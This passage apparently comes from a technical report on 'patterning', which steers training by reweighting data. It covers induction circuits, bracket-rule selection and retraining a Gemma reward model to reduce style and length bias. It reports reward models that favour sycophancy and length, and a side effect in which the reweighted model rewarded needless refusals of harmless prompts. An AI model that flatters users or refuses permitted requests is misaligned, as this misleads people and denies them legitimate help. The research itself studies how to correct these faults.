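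Physicists and chemists use a similar procedure, called coherent control, to control molecules with light. They first use weak light to find which frequencies a molecule responds to, then apply strong laser pulses at those frequencies, for example to break a chemical bond. Wang and Murfet also measure the response to tiny changes and then make large ones, although a response measured for tiny changes may not hold for large ones.

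### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on a language model with three million weights. Baker and colleagues had used the second component of this model's response matrix to link its induction circuit to repeated phrases. If the target is that structure alone, every other term of the pseudo-inverse is zero, so the solution is to reweight the data along the pattern paired with it.

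They measured how each of the 16 attention heads responded to each token in a large sample of the training data, and combined the 16 numbers for each token into a score along the second component. Continuations of repeated phrases had strongly negative scores. In a biology abstract, for example, rare technical terms had such scores only from their second appearance onward.

They used the score to set how much each token counted in the loss when training new networks. Tokens with scores below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and between −2 and 0 the weight changed gradually. For each setting, they trained four networks with different random seeds. They checked whether the circuit had formed with two established tests. One measures how strongly heads attend to the previous token, and the other measures how strongly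 they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

| Weight on repeated phrases | Induction circuit | Variance explained by the second component (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely failed to form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Formed as usual, typically with one induction head and sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and scored higher | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and scored higher, often with three induction heads | 2.16% |

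It isn't surprising that a network fails to learn a pattern when training ignores the examples of it. The networks trained with extra weight on those examples are more informative, because they show that the data can affect when the circuit forms and how many heads it includes. But the second component didn't explain more of the variance in these networks than in the one with normal weights. Their responses to repeated phrases grew sooner but ended up only slightly larger than normal.

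The reweighting differed from the exact solution. The second component contrasts repeated phrases with word endings, so the exact solution would also have changed the weights at the other end of the pattern, which Wang and Murfet left at 1. They also measured the responses in a finished network, then used them to reweight the data for new networks trained from scratch. The experiment therefore tested whether responses measured after training indicate which data help to build a structure, and in this case they did.

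Wang and Murfet compare patterning to the way an embryo's growth is guided by morphogens, chemical signals that help determine each cell's type. A small change in these signals at the right moment can have a large effect. Wang and Murfet's own experiment didn't use timing, because it kept the data weights fixed throughout training. Lee and colleagues' experiment with short windows suggests that timing could help, since the same extra weight sped up or held back the circuit's development depending on when it began. Wang and Murfet plan an "online" version that adjusts the data as structures emerge.

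### Side effects and cost

Ignoring repeated phrases also changed how the network responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Such changes are hard to avoid when the method targets only one component, because the target doesn't specify what should stay the same. Giving repeated phrases a weight of 2 or 4 had smaller effects on the other responses.

Wang and Murfet compared one network for each setting and found that all three altered weightings raised the loss on the original data. The network that ignored repeated phrases had the highest loss, which makes sense because such phrases are common in text. The loss also rose when the circuit formed early. A developer might accept a higher loss in exchange for a safety property.

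In two simpler experiments, Wang and Murfet altered the text by hand. When they replaced every run of spaces with a single space and retrained, the "spacing fin" on the map of tokens broke up. They then tried to create a similar structure for closing curly brackets by replacing half of them with runs of up to 50. A new fin appeared, arranged by the number of preceding brackets, and the loss on the original text barely changed. These experiments show that changing the data can create or remove a measurable structure. They don't test the patterning equation, because Wang and Murfet chose the changes by looking at the map of tokens.

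The main experiment took far more computation. Training the network takes the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one text through the network. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many, because every text had to pass through 19,200 slightly different versions of the network (16 heads × 4 sampling runs × 300 samples per run). To save computation, Wang and Murfet measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it to train for about 20,000.

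They expect measurement to take less compute relative to training in larger networks. For a fixed amount of measured text and a fixed number of heads, measurement compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas training compute grows with the square of that number if developers also increase the data in the most efficient proportion. But this advantage largely disappears if developers have to score every training text individually, because larger networks train on more text. For experiments like this one, Wang and Murfet suggest training a second network to predict the scores, or intervening only during short periods when a structure is forming.

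### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The aim of the next experiment was to choose which of two algorithms a network learns. It used Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which counting brackets and checking their nesting give the same correct answer on every training string. The two rules disagree on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. Accuracy on these strings is the share that the network rejects, so it is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that counts.

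Both rules have almost zero loss on the training data, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. With 200,000 training strings, lowering a rule's LLC by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 450, ignoring constant factors. A developer who wants networks to check nesting can therefore try to make the nesting rule simpler or the counting rule more complex.

Wang and Murfet turned this into a patterning problem with two observables, the estimated LLCs of the two solutions. The matrix χ has two rows. The entries of χ_N show how much extra weight on each training string would raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and the entries of χ_C show the same for counting. The target (−ε, +ε) lowers the first LLC and raises the second, where ε is a small number. Solving the equation gives

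dh = ε/(ac − b²) · [(a + b)·χ_C − (b + c)·χ_N]

where a and c are the squared lengths of χ_N and χ_C, and b is the sum of the products of their entries. If the two rows have the same length, this simplifies to

dh = ε/(a − b) · (χ_C − χ_N)

Strings that make counting more complex than they make nesting should therefore get more weight. To favour counting instead, the signs are reversed.

To estimate the two rows, Wang and Murfet measured the responses of 30 of the original networks to 1,024 training strings. They averaged the three networks that were best at rejecting strings like "))((" and the three that were worst, then looked at the strings with the largest differences. They identified two kinds:

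- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". These raised the LLC of nesting more than that of counting.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and spend more steps with closing brackets ahead than with opening brackets ahead, as in "))()". These had the opposite effect.

Both kinds are malformed under either rule. Wang and Murfet wrote programs to generate thousands more of each, then replaced some of the original malformed strings with them. One new dataset contained 18,300 "almost nested" strings, with two copies of each, and the other contained 19,000 "almost equal" strings, with four copies of each. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data.

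| Training data | Expected change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on strings like "))((" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting | Much higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

As planned, the "almost nested" strings made the nesting solution more complex while hardly affecting the counting solution, and all 100 networks learned to count.

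The "almost equal" strings also led more networks to learn nesting, as intended, but by a different mechanism. They were supposed to make counting more complex, but they made both solutions simpler. The effect was much larger on nesting, so the difference between the LLCs still moved in its favour. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because the changes to the data were large.

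Another possible explanation is how they generated the strings. Their program required that, at every point in an "almost equal" string, closing brackets had been ahead for at least as many steps as opening brackets. Such a string must begin with a closing bracket, so it breaks the nesting rule at the first symbol, which should make it easy for a network that checks nesting to reject. An "almost nested" string breaks the rule only in the last two symbols.

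This also makes the mean accuracy of 0.497 harder to interpret. A network that rejected any string starting with a closing bracket would reject many of the test strings without checking whether the other brackets were nested correctly. Li and colleagues found that some networks used this shortcut on the test strings, but only one-layer networks trained without weight decay.

The effect of the "almost equal" strings was also smaller. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how common such strings already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are "almost equal" and only about 500 are "almost nested". The new datasets therefore contained roughly twenty times as many "almost equal" strings as before and roughly seventy times as many "almost nested" ones.

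Wang and Murfet see the results as further evidence that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. The direction of the shifts supports this. But the formula predicts that nearly all networks will learn the same rule unless the two free energies are very close. Networks trained on the original data were divided between the rules, so the starting weights and the order of the data evidently still mattered.

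### How much did the theory contribute?

The theory's clearest success is the "almost nested" result. The susceptibilities predicted that adding these strings would favour counting, and it did in every network. Someone choosing data by intuition might have added them to teach nesting, because they look like near misses that would force a network to check carefully. The theory also supplied the idea of changing a solution's complexity rather than its loss, which made it possible to steer the networks using only strings on which the two rules agree.

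However, neither experiment used the weights that the equation gives. In the language model experiment, the researchers already knew what the induction circuit did and which component represented it, and they chose the thresholds and weights themselves. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet described what the extreme strings had in common and generated new strings to fit that description. On the "almost equal" side, the most extreme strings were well-formed but harder to describe, so the researchers used malformed strings that were nearly as extreme. They chose the number of copies separately. A new string could share the visible features of the measured ones without having the same effect on the LLC, which might also explain the unexpected mechanism.

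The experiments therefore support the theory's predictions about direction much more than its predictions about size. With only two rules to choose between, a random change that had any effect would push the networks in the intended direction about half the time, so the "almost equal" result is weak evidence on its own, particularly since the prediction about the LLCs was wrong. The measurements inside the network are more informative here than the final accuracies, because they showed an error that the accuracies would not have shown.

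Neither experiment compared patterning with a simpler way to choose the data. In the language model, a program that searches for repeated phrases might have found much the same tokens with a tiny fraction of the computation. In the bracket task, the researchers needed strings like "))((" to tell which rule each network had learned. A developer who has such strings can just add them to the training data with the correct answer. Patterning would be more useful if developers could identify the rule without them. Attention patterns might make this possible, since Li and colleagues found that the patterns on ordinary training strings usually showed which networks checked nesting.

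The method also required measuring examples of both solutions. Developers who want to steer a model away from a bad solution may have a model that has learned it, but none that has learned the good one. In that case they need a target they can measure in the flawed model alone. Wang and colleagues did this with a reward model of nine billion weights, using its losses on a benchmark as the observables.

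## Does it work on a real alignment dataset?

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used patterning to reduce a reward model's bias towards long, heavily formatted answers. The reward model is about 3,000 times as large as the language model in the induction experiment, and it learned from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. This experiment tests the theory more directly than the earlier ones because the researchers used the patterning equation to calculate a weight for every training example.

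### How reward models come to prefer long answers

Because RLHF trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, the language model can pick up any bias in the scores. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

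P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₊ − r₋)))

Here r₊ is the score of the chosen answer and r₋ is the score of the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

A reward model can lower this loss by using anything that helps predict the chosen answer, including its length. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the chosen answer is longer in 56% to 63% of pairs in public datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that a set of superficial features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality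 reward models and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

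RM-Bench is a benchmark of 1,327 prompts that separates this kind of bias from errors of judgement. It covers chat, code, maths and safety, and each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

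- Easy: the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

One of the best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would score 50%. A model that ignored style would have similar accuracy on all three.

### From a benchmark to 74,508 weights

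Wang and colleagues started with Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and trained it as a reward model on the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They used SGLD to draw 400 samples of weights close to the trained ones. For each sample, they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on each RM-Bench split. They computed each split's susceptibility to each pair from the covariance between their losses. They excluded 2,504 pairs because cutting off long prompts had made the two answers identical, which left 74,508.

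The first target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The target raises the loss on Easy because a model that relies on style does better there than it would by using content alone.

The pseudo-inverse turned this target into a score, s, for each training pair. A pair gets a high score if its effects on the three losses match the target, after a correction for how the losses tend to move together. Its weight in training is then

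ρ = 1 + α·s

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Wang and colleagues chose the target and a strength of 250 after trying several combinations. Finally, they trained Gemma 2 9B again on the reweighted pairs.

The dataset includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, a collection that other researchers built to counteract style bias. These pairs provide a useful check because the weight calculation used no information about where each pair came from. On average, giving them more weight would raise the loss on Easy chat comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. Their average weight was 1.045, compared with 0.966 for the whole dataset.

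### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues also tried a fifteen-part target, with one part for each of the three splits in each of five domains. They counted safety as two domains, harmful prompts that the model should refuse and harmless prompts that it should answer. In each domain, the target was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and leave the Normal loss unchanged.

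They used RewardBench 2 as a second benchmark, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built from 1,865 prompts. In most of its tests, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five training runs, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
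|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 (−14.0) | 69.1 (−1.5) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 (−5.6) | 71.2 (+0.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |
| Weaker three-part target | 80.8 (−6.8) | 69.8 (−0.8) | 51.5 (+9.2) | 67.4 (+0.5) | 77.2 (−0.2) |

The gains on Hard for the two main targets are much larger than their standard error of 1.2 points, which reflects variation between training runs. But the runs for each target shared one set of weights, so the standard error doesn't include errors in the susceptibilities.

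The three-part target made the model less biased by style, but no better at judging content. Its accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. A model with that accuracy on Normal that ignored style completely would score about 70% on all three splits. With the three-part target, accuracy on Easy fell most of the way to 70%, and accuracy on Hard rose about halfway to it.

The effect also varied greatly between domains. In chat, the original model scored 90.5% on Easy and 29.9% on Hard, and the new one scored 65.5% and 65.9%. In code, both scores changed by less than half a percentage point.

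Accuracy on Hard can be misleading on its own, since a model that just preferred short answers would do well there. Wang and colleagues showed this by reweighting the pairs using only the difference in length between the two answers. In a single run, the resulting model scored 72.0% on Hard but only 46.3% on Easy, and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They matched the strength of this reweighting to patterning rather than tuning it, so a weaker version might do better. The comparison still shows that patterning did more than penalise length.

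Length still mattered more than any other surface feature they measured. For the three-part target, a pair's weight correlated at −0.23 with how much longer the chosen answer was. The weights also correlated weakly with headings, bullet points and numbered lists, but these correlations almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. The intervention therefore doesn't seem to have acted on formatting separately from length, although RM-Bench tests for both.

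### Tracing a side effect to its data

The three-part target reduced accuracy most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer these prompts rather than refuse. Accuracy in this domain fell by 44.1 points on the Easy comparisons, from 96.3% to 52.2%, and by 16.8 points on the Normal ones.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the intervention had weakened similar examples in the training data, since a full answer is usually much longer than a refusal. They searched for common refusal phrases and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal. In 2,112 of these, the chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. These 2,112 had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% had negative weights.

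Length accounts for about 60% of the gap between 0.27 and the overall average. Other pairs with an equally large difference in length, but no refusal on the rejected side, had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the gap seems to be specific to refusals. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and had harmless prompts written to look suspicious.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained the model again, five times as before.

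| Change from the original model, in points | Three-part target | With the 2,112 weights reset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, Easy | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Harmless prompts, Normal | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| All domains, Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Resetting less than 3% of the weights removed a little over two-thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard. This is good causal evidence because it comes from retraining. Resetting an equally large group of other low-weight pairs for comparison would have made it stronger.

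The researchers didn't find the problem from the weights alone. They saw from the benchmark which domain had suffered and worked out what kind of training example to look for. They then used the weights to see which of those examples the intervention had suppressed. A developer whose tests didn't cover that domain might have released a model that rewarded needless refusals.

The fifteen-part target almost eliminated this side effect, lowering accuracy on the Easy comparisons by only 1.7 points. Its weights also had almost no correlation with length. But it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, about three times as much as the three-part target did. The more detailed target may have fitted peculiarities of RM-Bench, which would explain why overall accuracy rose on that benchmark but fell on RewardBench 2. The larger change it made to the weights may also have contributed to the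 fall. The weaker three-part target achieved nearly the same gain on Hard with almost no loss on RewardBench 2, though in the one run for which Wang and colleagues give results by domain, it still lowered Easy accuracy on harmless prompts by 24.9 points.

### Using the same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues then used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models, without measuring any new susceptibilities.

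| Model | Three-part target: Hard | Three-part target: RewardBench 2 | Fifteen-part target: Hard | Fifteen-part target: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked well on smaller and larger models from the same family. This suggests that they capture something about the data that isn't specific to one trained network, and that developers could calculate them on a small model and use them on a larger one. They worked much less well on Llama, a model from Meta. The gain there was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. The fifteen-part target lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score as much as it had for the original model, with almost none of the benefit. Whether a pair encourages a style bias must therefore depend partly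 on the model or on how it is trained.

Reusing the weights matters because they take a lot of computation to produce. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires training the reward model again.

### Comparison with SteerRM

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce the same bias without retraining. They use existing sparse autoencoders to break the reward model's activations into features. They compare 500 answers in Markdown with the same answers in plain text to find the features that respond to formatting. Whenever the model scores an answer, they zero out the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently.

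On six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on Hard by 3.4 to 10.3 points (7.3 on average) and lowered accuracy on Easy by an average of 5.1 points. When Sun and colleagues chose the features using answers from RM-Bench itself, the gain on one of the models rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points. Wang and colleagues consider 13.2 the fairest figure to compare with their own gain of 14.2 points, because they also used RM-Bench to design their intervention.

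They call 13.2 points the strongest gain Sun and colleagues report, but *SteerRM* contains larger ones. Features found in one reward model raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points in a second model and by 28.4 points in a third. The third model became much worse overall, and its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The second lost 11.2 points on Easy but improved slightly overall, a result about as good as that of the three-part target.

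Patterning matches SteerRM's best results but doesn't clearly beat them, and it takes far more compute. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same reward model. On two-billion-parameter Gemma models, patterning gained 16.0 points with borrowed weights and SteerRM gained 5.7. SteerRM did better on Llama.

Patterning's main advantage is that developers don't have to name the bias or find features that represent it. They only need a benchmark on which a biased model and an unbiased one would have different losses. Sun and colleagues' method requires pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, which are easy to produce for Markdown but may be harder for sycophancy. Both methods leave the preference data as they are, whereas other developers have reached much higher accuracy on Hard by curating millions of new pairs.

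### Weak points in the evidence

Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from the model's losses on the same RM-Bench comparisons that they later used to test it. They also used RM-Bench to choose the target and strength. They didn't train the model on the benchmark's answers, so it couldn't have memorised them, but the weights could still favour training pairs that happen to help with these prompts. Calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new prompts.

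RewardBench 2 is a better check because Wang and colleagues didn't use it to calculate the weights. However, they looked at its results when choosing the targets and strengths, so the losses on a completely new benchmark may be larger than the 1.4 and 4.3 points lost on this one.

The equation also gave negative weights to 5.3% of pairs for the three-part target and 18.1% for the fifteen-part target, partly because the intervention was too strong for the linear approximation to be reliable. Used directly, a negative weight would train the model to increase its loss on that pair. The loss has no upper limit, so a few such pairs could dominate training. Wang and colleagues instead swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and made the weights positive. For more than a quarter of the 2,112 refusal pairs, this meant training the model to prefer the refusal.

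A swap pushes the scores in the same direction as a negative weight, but not equally hard. If the chosen answer scores f points higher than the rejected one, the swap pushes e^f times as hard as the equation prescribes. That is about seven times as hard when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and about a seventh as hard when it trails by 2. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a more principled treatment. Results obtained with the swap therefore don't show how well the exact solution would work.

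The experiment is also a limited test of the underlying theory. All the observables were losses on a benchmark, so patterning here amounts to choosing data with Bayesian influence functions. Wang and colleagues expect a bias to leave traces in the geometry around the trained weights, but they didn't examine the model's internal structure before or after retraining. They also didn't compare their data weights with ones from classical influence functions, which might have worked just as well.

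Finally, they didn't use the new reward model to train a language model, which is what reward models are for. Liu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.55, p = 0.07) between a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and how well language models trained with it performed. Malik and colleagues found that the best choice of reward model also depends on the language model, and that results can be much worse when the two come from different model families.

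Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on answer length. Its average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers, such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, can't reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or has instead shifted it to another feature or gone too far. They recommend using the corrected reward model either to train a language model or, with no further training, to pick the best of several answers from an existing one, and then checking the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy.

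## When does the linear approximation fail?

Linear response treats the effect of new data as proportional to its amount. If 1% more code in the training data raises an observable by 0.1, then 10% more should raise it by 1. This proportionality is exact only for an infinitesimal shift in the data. For larger shifts, it is a good approximation if the posterior changes smoothly with the data and a single basin contains all the weights that matter.

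How small the shift must be for the linear approximation to hold depends on the posterior. The derivation of the covariance formula replaced exp(−nβhΔL) with 1 − nβhΔL, where h is the share of new data and ΔL is how much worse a given setting of the weights does on the new data than on the old. This is accurate when nβh times the spread of ΔL across the posterior is well below 1. Inside one basin, the spread shrinks as nβ grows, which partly offsets the increase in nβ. Between two basins it doesn't shrink, because each solution keeps its own loss on the new data. The approximation is therefore most likely to fail when the posterior can switch from one solution to another.

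Patterning ends with retraining, which breaks all three assumptions. The changes to the data are large. Wang and Murfet made "almost nested" strings about seventy times as common. They measured the response around finished networks but then trained new ones from scratch. Training passes through stages, some of them abrupt, that such a measurement doesn't cover. A new network can also end up in a different basin, which was the purpose of the bracket experiment.

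### A model with two basins

Suppose the posterior has just two basins, A and B, and that mixing in a share h of new data raises the loss in A by δh more than in B. The formula for the odds between two solutions then gives log-odds of c − nβδh in favour of A, where c is the log-odds before the change. This leaves out any change in the LLCs themselves. The share of the posterior in A is

share of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − nβδh)))

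Let c = 5, nβ = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. If both solutions fit the original data equally well, a difference of about 0.72 in their LLCs would produce this value of c, since 0.72 × ln 1,000 ≈ 5. The slope of the curve is −nβδ times the product of the shares of A and B.

| Share of new data, h | True share of A | Linear forecast from h = 0 | Slope at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | −0.66 |
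| 0.02 | 0.953 | 0.980 | −4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.960 | −25 |
| 0.08 | 0.047 | 0.940 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.927 | −0.66 |

At h = 0.1, the linear forecast for A's share of the posterior is still 93%, but the true share is less than 1%. A developer who used the linear approximation to calculate how much new data would reduce A's share to a half would get 74% of the mixture, when 5% is enough.

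A weak measured response therefore doesn't show that the data have little influence. The slope is 38 times as steep in the middle of the switch as at the start, although the data and the two solutions are the same. A linear forecast from the middle overestimates the change instead. Extending the slope from h = 0.05 to h = 0.1 gives A an impossible share of −75%.

A larger dataset makes the switch sharper. With nβ = 100,000 and the same two solutions, the switch comes at h ≈ 0.0008 instead of 0.05, and the linear forecast at that point would still give A 99.8%. If β is 1, that is about 83 new examples in 100,000, compared with 50 in 1,000. A small number of examples that separate two solutions can therefore cause a switch between them, even when the measured response doesn't predict it.

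### What a local posterior leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that the sampler can reach both basins. The covariance over the whole posterior includes a term for the difference between basins, and Lee and colleagues used this term to explain why influence can peak during a transition. In practice, researchers sample close to one trained network, so every sample lies in A. This removes the term, and the switch contributes nothing to the measured response.

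Replacing the linear approximation with the exact formula would not solve this, because local sampling gives no samples in B to reweight. A sampler that could reach both basins would put about 3 of every 400 independent samples in B. At h = 0.1, the exact factor exp(−nβhΔL) would give each of those three about 22,000 times the weight of a sample in A, and the forecast would be roughly right.

Elliott and Murfet describe the same effect in the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. At low temperatures nearly all the spins point the same way, and that direction is equally likely to be up or down. When both possibilities are included in the average, each spin covaries strongly with the rest. But the simulation got stuck with the spins pointing one way, so the measured covariances dropped sharply. They compare this to sampling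 a neural network within one basin.

Their simulation also suggests that a large response can be less specific. A wall with a single gap divided the grid into two halves. At moderate temperatures, the half containing a chosen spin responded to it more than 25 times as strongly as the other half. Near the critical temperature, where order spreads across the whole grid, both halves responded strongly and the ratio fell towards 1. If networks behave similarly, measuring a susceptibility close to a transition could reveal that something is changing but not which part is responsible.

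Local sampling is still useful because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the local posterior describes the solution that training found, whereas the whole posterior may cover many basins. That suits interpretability, but a developer about to retrain also needs to know about alternative solutions. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet studied these by measuring networks that had already learned each rule.

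### Transitions in the posterior and in training

The switch from A to B is a phase transition of the posterior that happens as the data mixture changes. A similar switch can happen as the number of examples grows. Neither is a change over time, unlike an abrupt change during a training run, in which one set of weights moves quickly from one solution to another. A run can stay in its old basin long after the posterior assigns more probability to a new one.

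Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, studied transitions of the posterior without any training runs. Plummer varied the inverse temperature β, which affects the posterior in the same way as repeating the whole dataset more or fewer times, in a mixture of bell curves, a regression with a limited number of independent components, and a network with ten hidden units. In each case, the chosen measure of structure varied most across the posterior near the point where one structure replaced another. In the network, this happened where solutions with different numbers of active units coexisted. These results fit the two-basin picture, but Plummer calls the experiments illustrative, and they changed the temperature rather than the data mixture.

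The evidence connecting such transitions to training is indirect. Hitchcock and colleagues treat the neighbourhood of each saved copy of a network as one solution in a posterior. They found that the collision susceptibility of their particle network changed sign as the network learned to handle collisions. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that influence between repeated phrases grew while the induction circuit formed. In both experiments, a measurement of the local posterior changed along with the network, but neither experiment located the point at which the whole posterior switches and then checked whether training switched there too.

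Some measurements miss a change altogether. When Hitchcock and colleagues let all the weights vary, instead of only those in the attention heads, the collision susceptibility stayed flat throughout training.

A transition in the data also needn't produce one in the network. On a very large grid of randomly filled squares, a connected path from bottom to top suddenly becomes likely once about 59% of the squares are filled. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the susceptibilities near that density. They hadn't designed the experiment to look for such an effect, and their grids were only 16 squares wide, which is probably too small for a sharp transition.

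Transitions therefore limit steering, even though they make large effects easier to produce. Near a transition, a small change in the data can move the posterior a long way, but the linear forecast holds only over a very short range. Far from a transition, the forecast is accurate for small changes, but it can't be used to tell how close the transition is.

### How far practice goes beyond the linear range

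The reward-model experiment was well outside the linear range. The theory predicts a shift of αβ times the target, so the size of the shift depends on β as well as the strength setting, α. Wang and colleagues sampled at nβ = 300 with 74,508 training pairs, so β was about 0.004, and αβ was about 1.0 for the three-part target and 1.4 for the fifteen-part target.

For the three-part target, linear response thus predicts that the loss on Hard comparisons falls by about 2. The loss can't be negative, and a model that gave both answers equal probability in every comparison would have a loss of only 0.69. So the loss could fall by 2 only if the original model was confidently wrong about many of the comparisons.

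The fifteen-part target set a separate strength for each domain, so it also tests whether larger targets produced larger effects.

| Domain | Predicted change in Hard loss | Original Hard accuracy | Change in Hard accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −2.1 | 29.9% | +12.1 |
| Code | −2.8 | 29.1% | +2.1 |
| Maths | −1.4 | 21.4% | +22.7 |
| Harmful prompts | −1.4 | 96.9% | +0.8 |
| Harmless prompts | −1.4 | 74.9% | +9.8 |

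The predicted improvements had little relation to the measured gains. Code had the largest predicted improvement, but its gain was smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points. Maths gained ten times as much, although its predicted improvement was half as large. The prediction for harmful prompts was almost certainly impossible, since a model that is right 96.9% of the time would normally have an average loss far below 1.4. The comparison is rough because accuracy and loss can change differently, but the mismatch is too large to support the predicted sizes.

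Wang and colleagues treat linear response as giving only the direction of the change to the data, and describe its usefulness at this strength as an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory. Even the direction may have been partly wrong. The three-part target included a lower loss on Normal comparisons, but accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points. Earlier, the "almost equal" strings had lowered an LLC that they were meant to raise.

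### Errors from inverting the response matrix

Inverting the matrix can give inaccurate results even when the response is perfectly linear, because inversion magnifies errors in small singular values. Elliott and Murfet calculate that a small error e in a singular value σ becomes an error of about e/σ² in the pseudo-inverse. An error of 0.01 stays at about 0.01 if σ is 1 but grows to about 1 if σ is 0.1.

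The worst case is a structure that doesn't respond to the data at all. Its true singular value is zero, so the exact pseudo-inverse leaves it out. But if noise makes the measured value 0.01, the pseudo-inverse multiplies that part of the target by 100. The developer would then make a very large change to the data without affecting the structure it was meant to change.

Ridge regularisation, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ), removes this sudden jump. With κ = 0.01, the multipliers are as follows.

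| Measured σ | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

The ridge multiplier cannot exceed 1/(2√κ), which is 5 here. Elliott and Murfet show that, for any fixed κ, the estimated ridge inverse converges to the true ridge inverse as the amount of data grows. But ridge regularisation introduces a bias, so a structure with a σ of 0.1 gets only half the change it needs. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse for the reward model and didn't investigate whether ridge regularisation would change their results.

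A linear forecast is least reliable for the largest changes to the data, and structures that respond weakly need the largest changes. Ridge regularisation doesn't make the response linear.

### Smaller steps and repeated measurement

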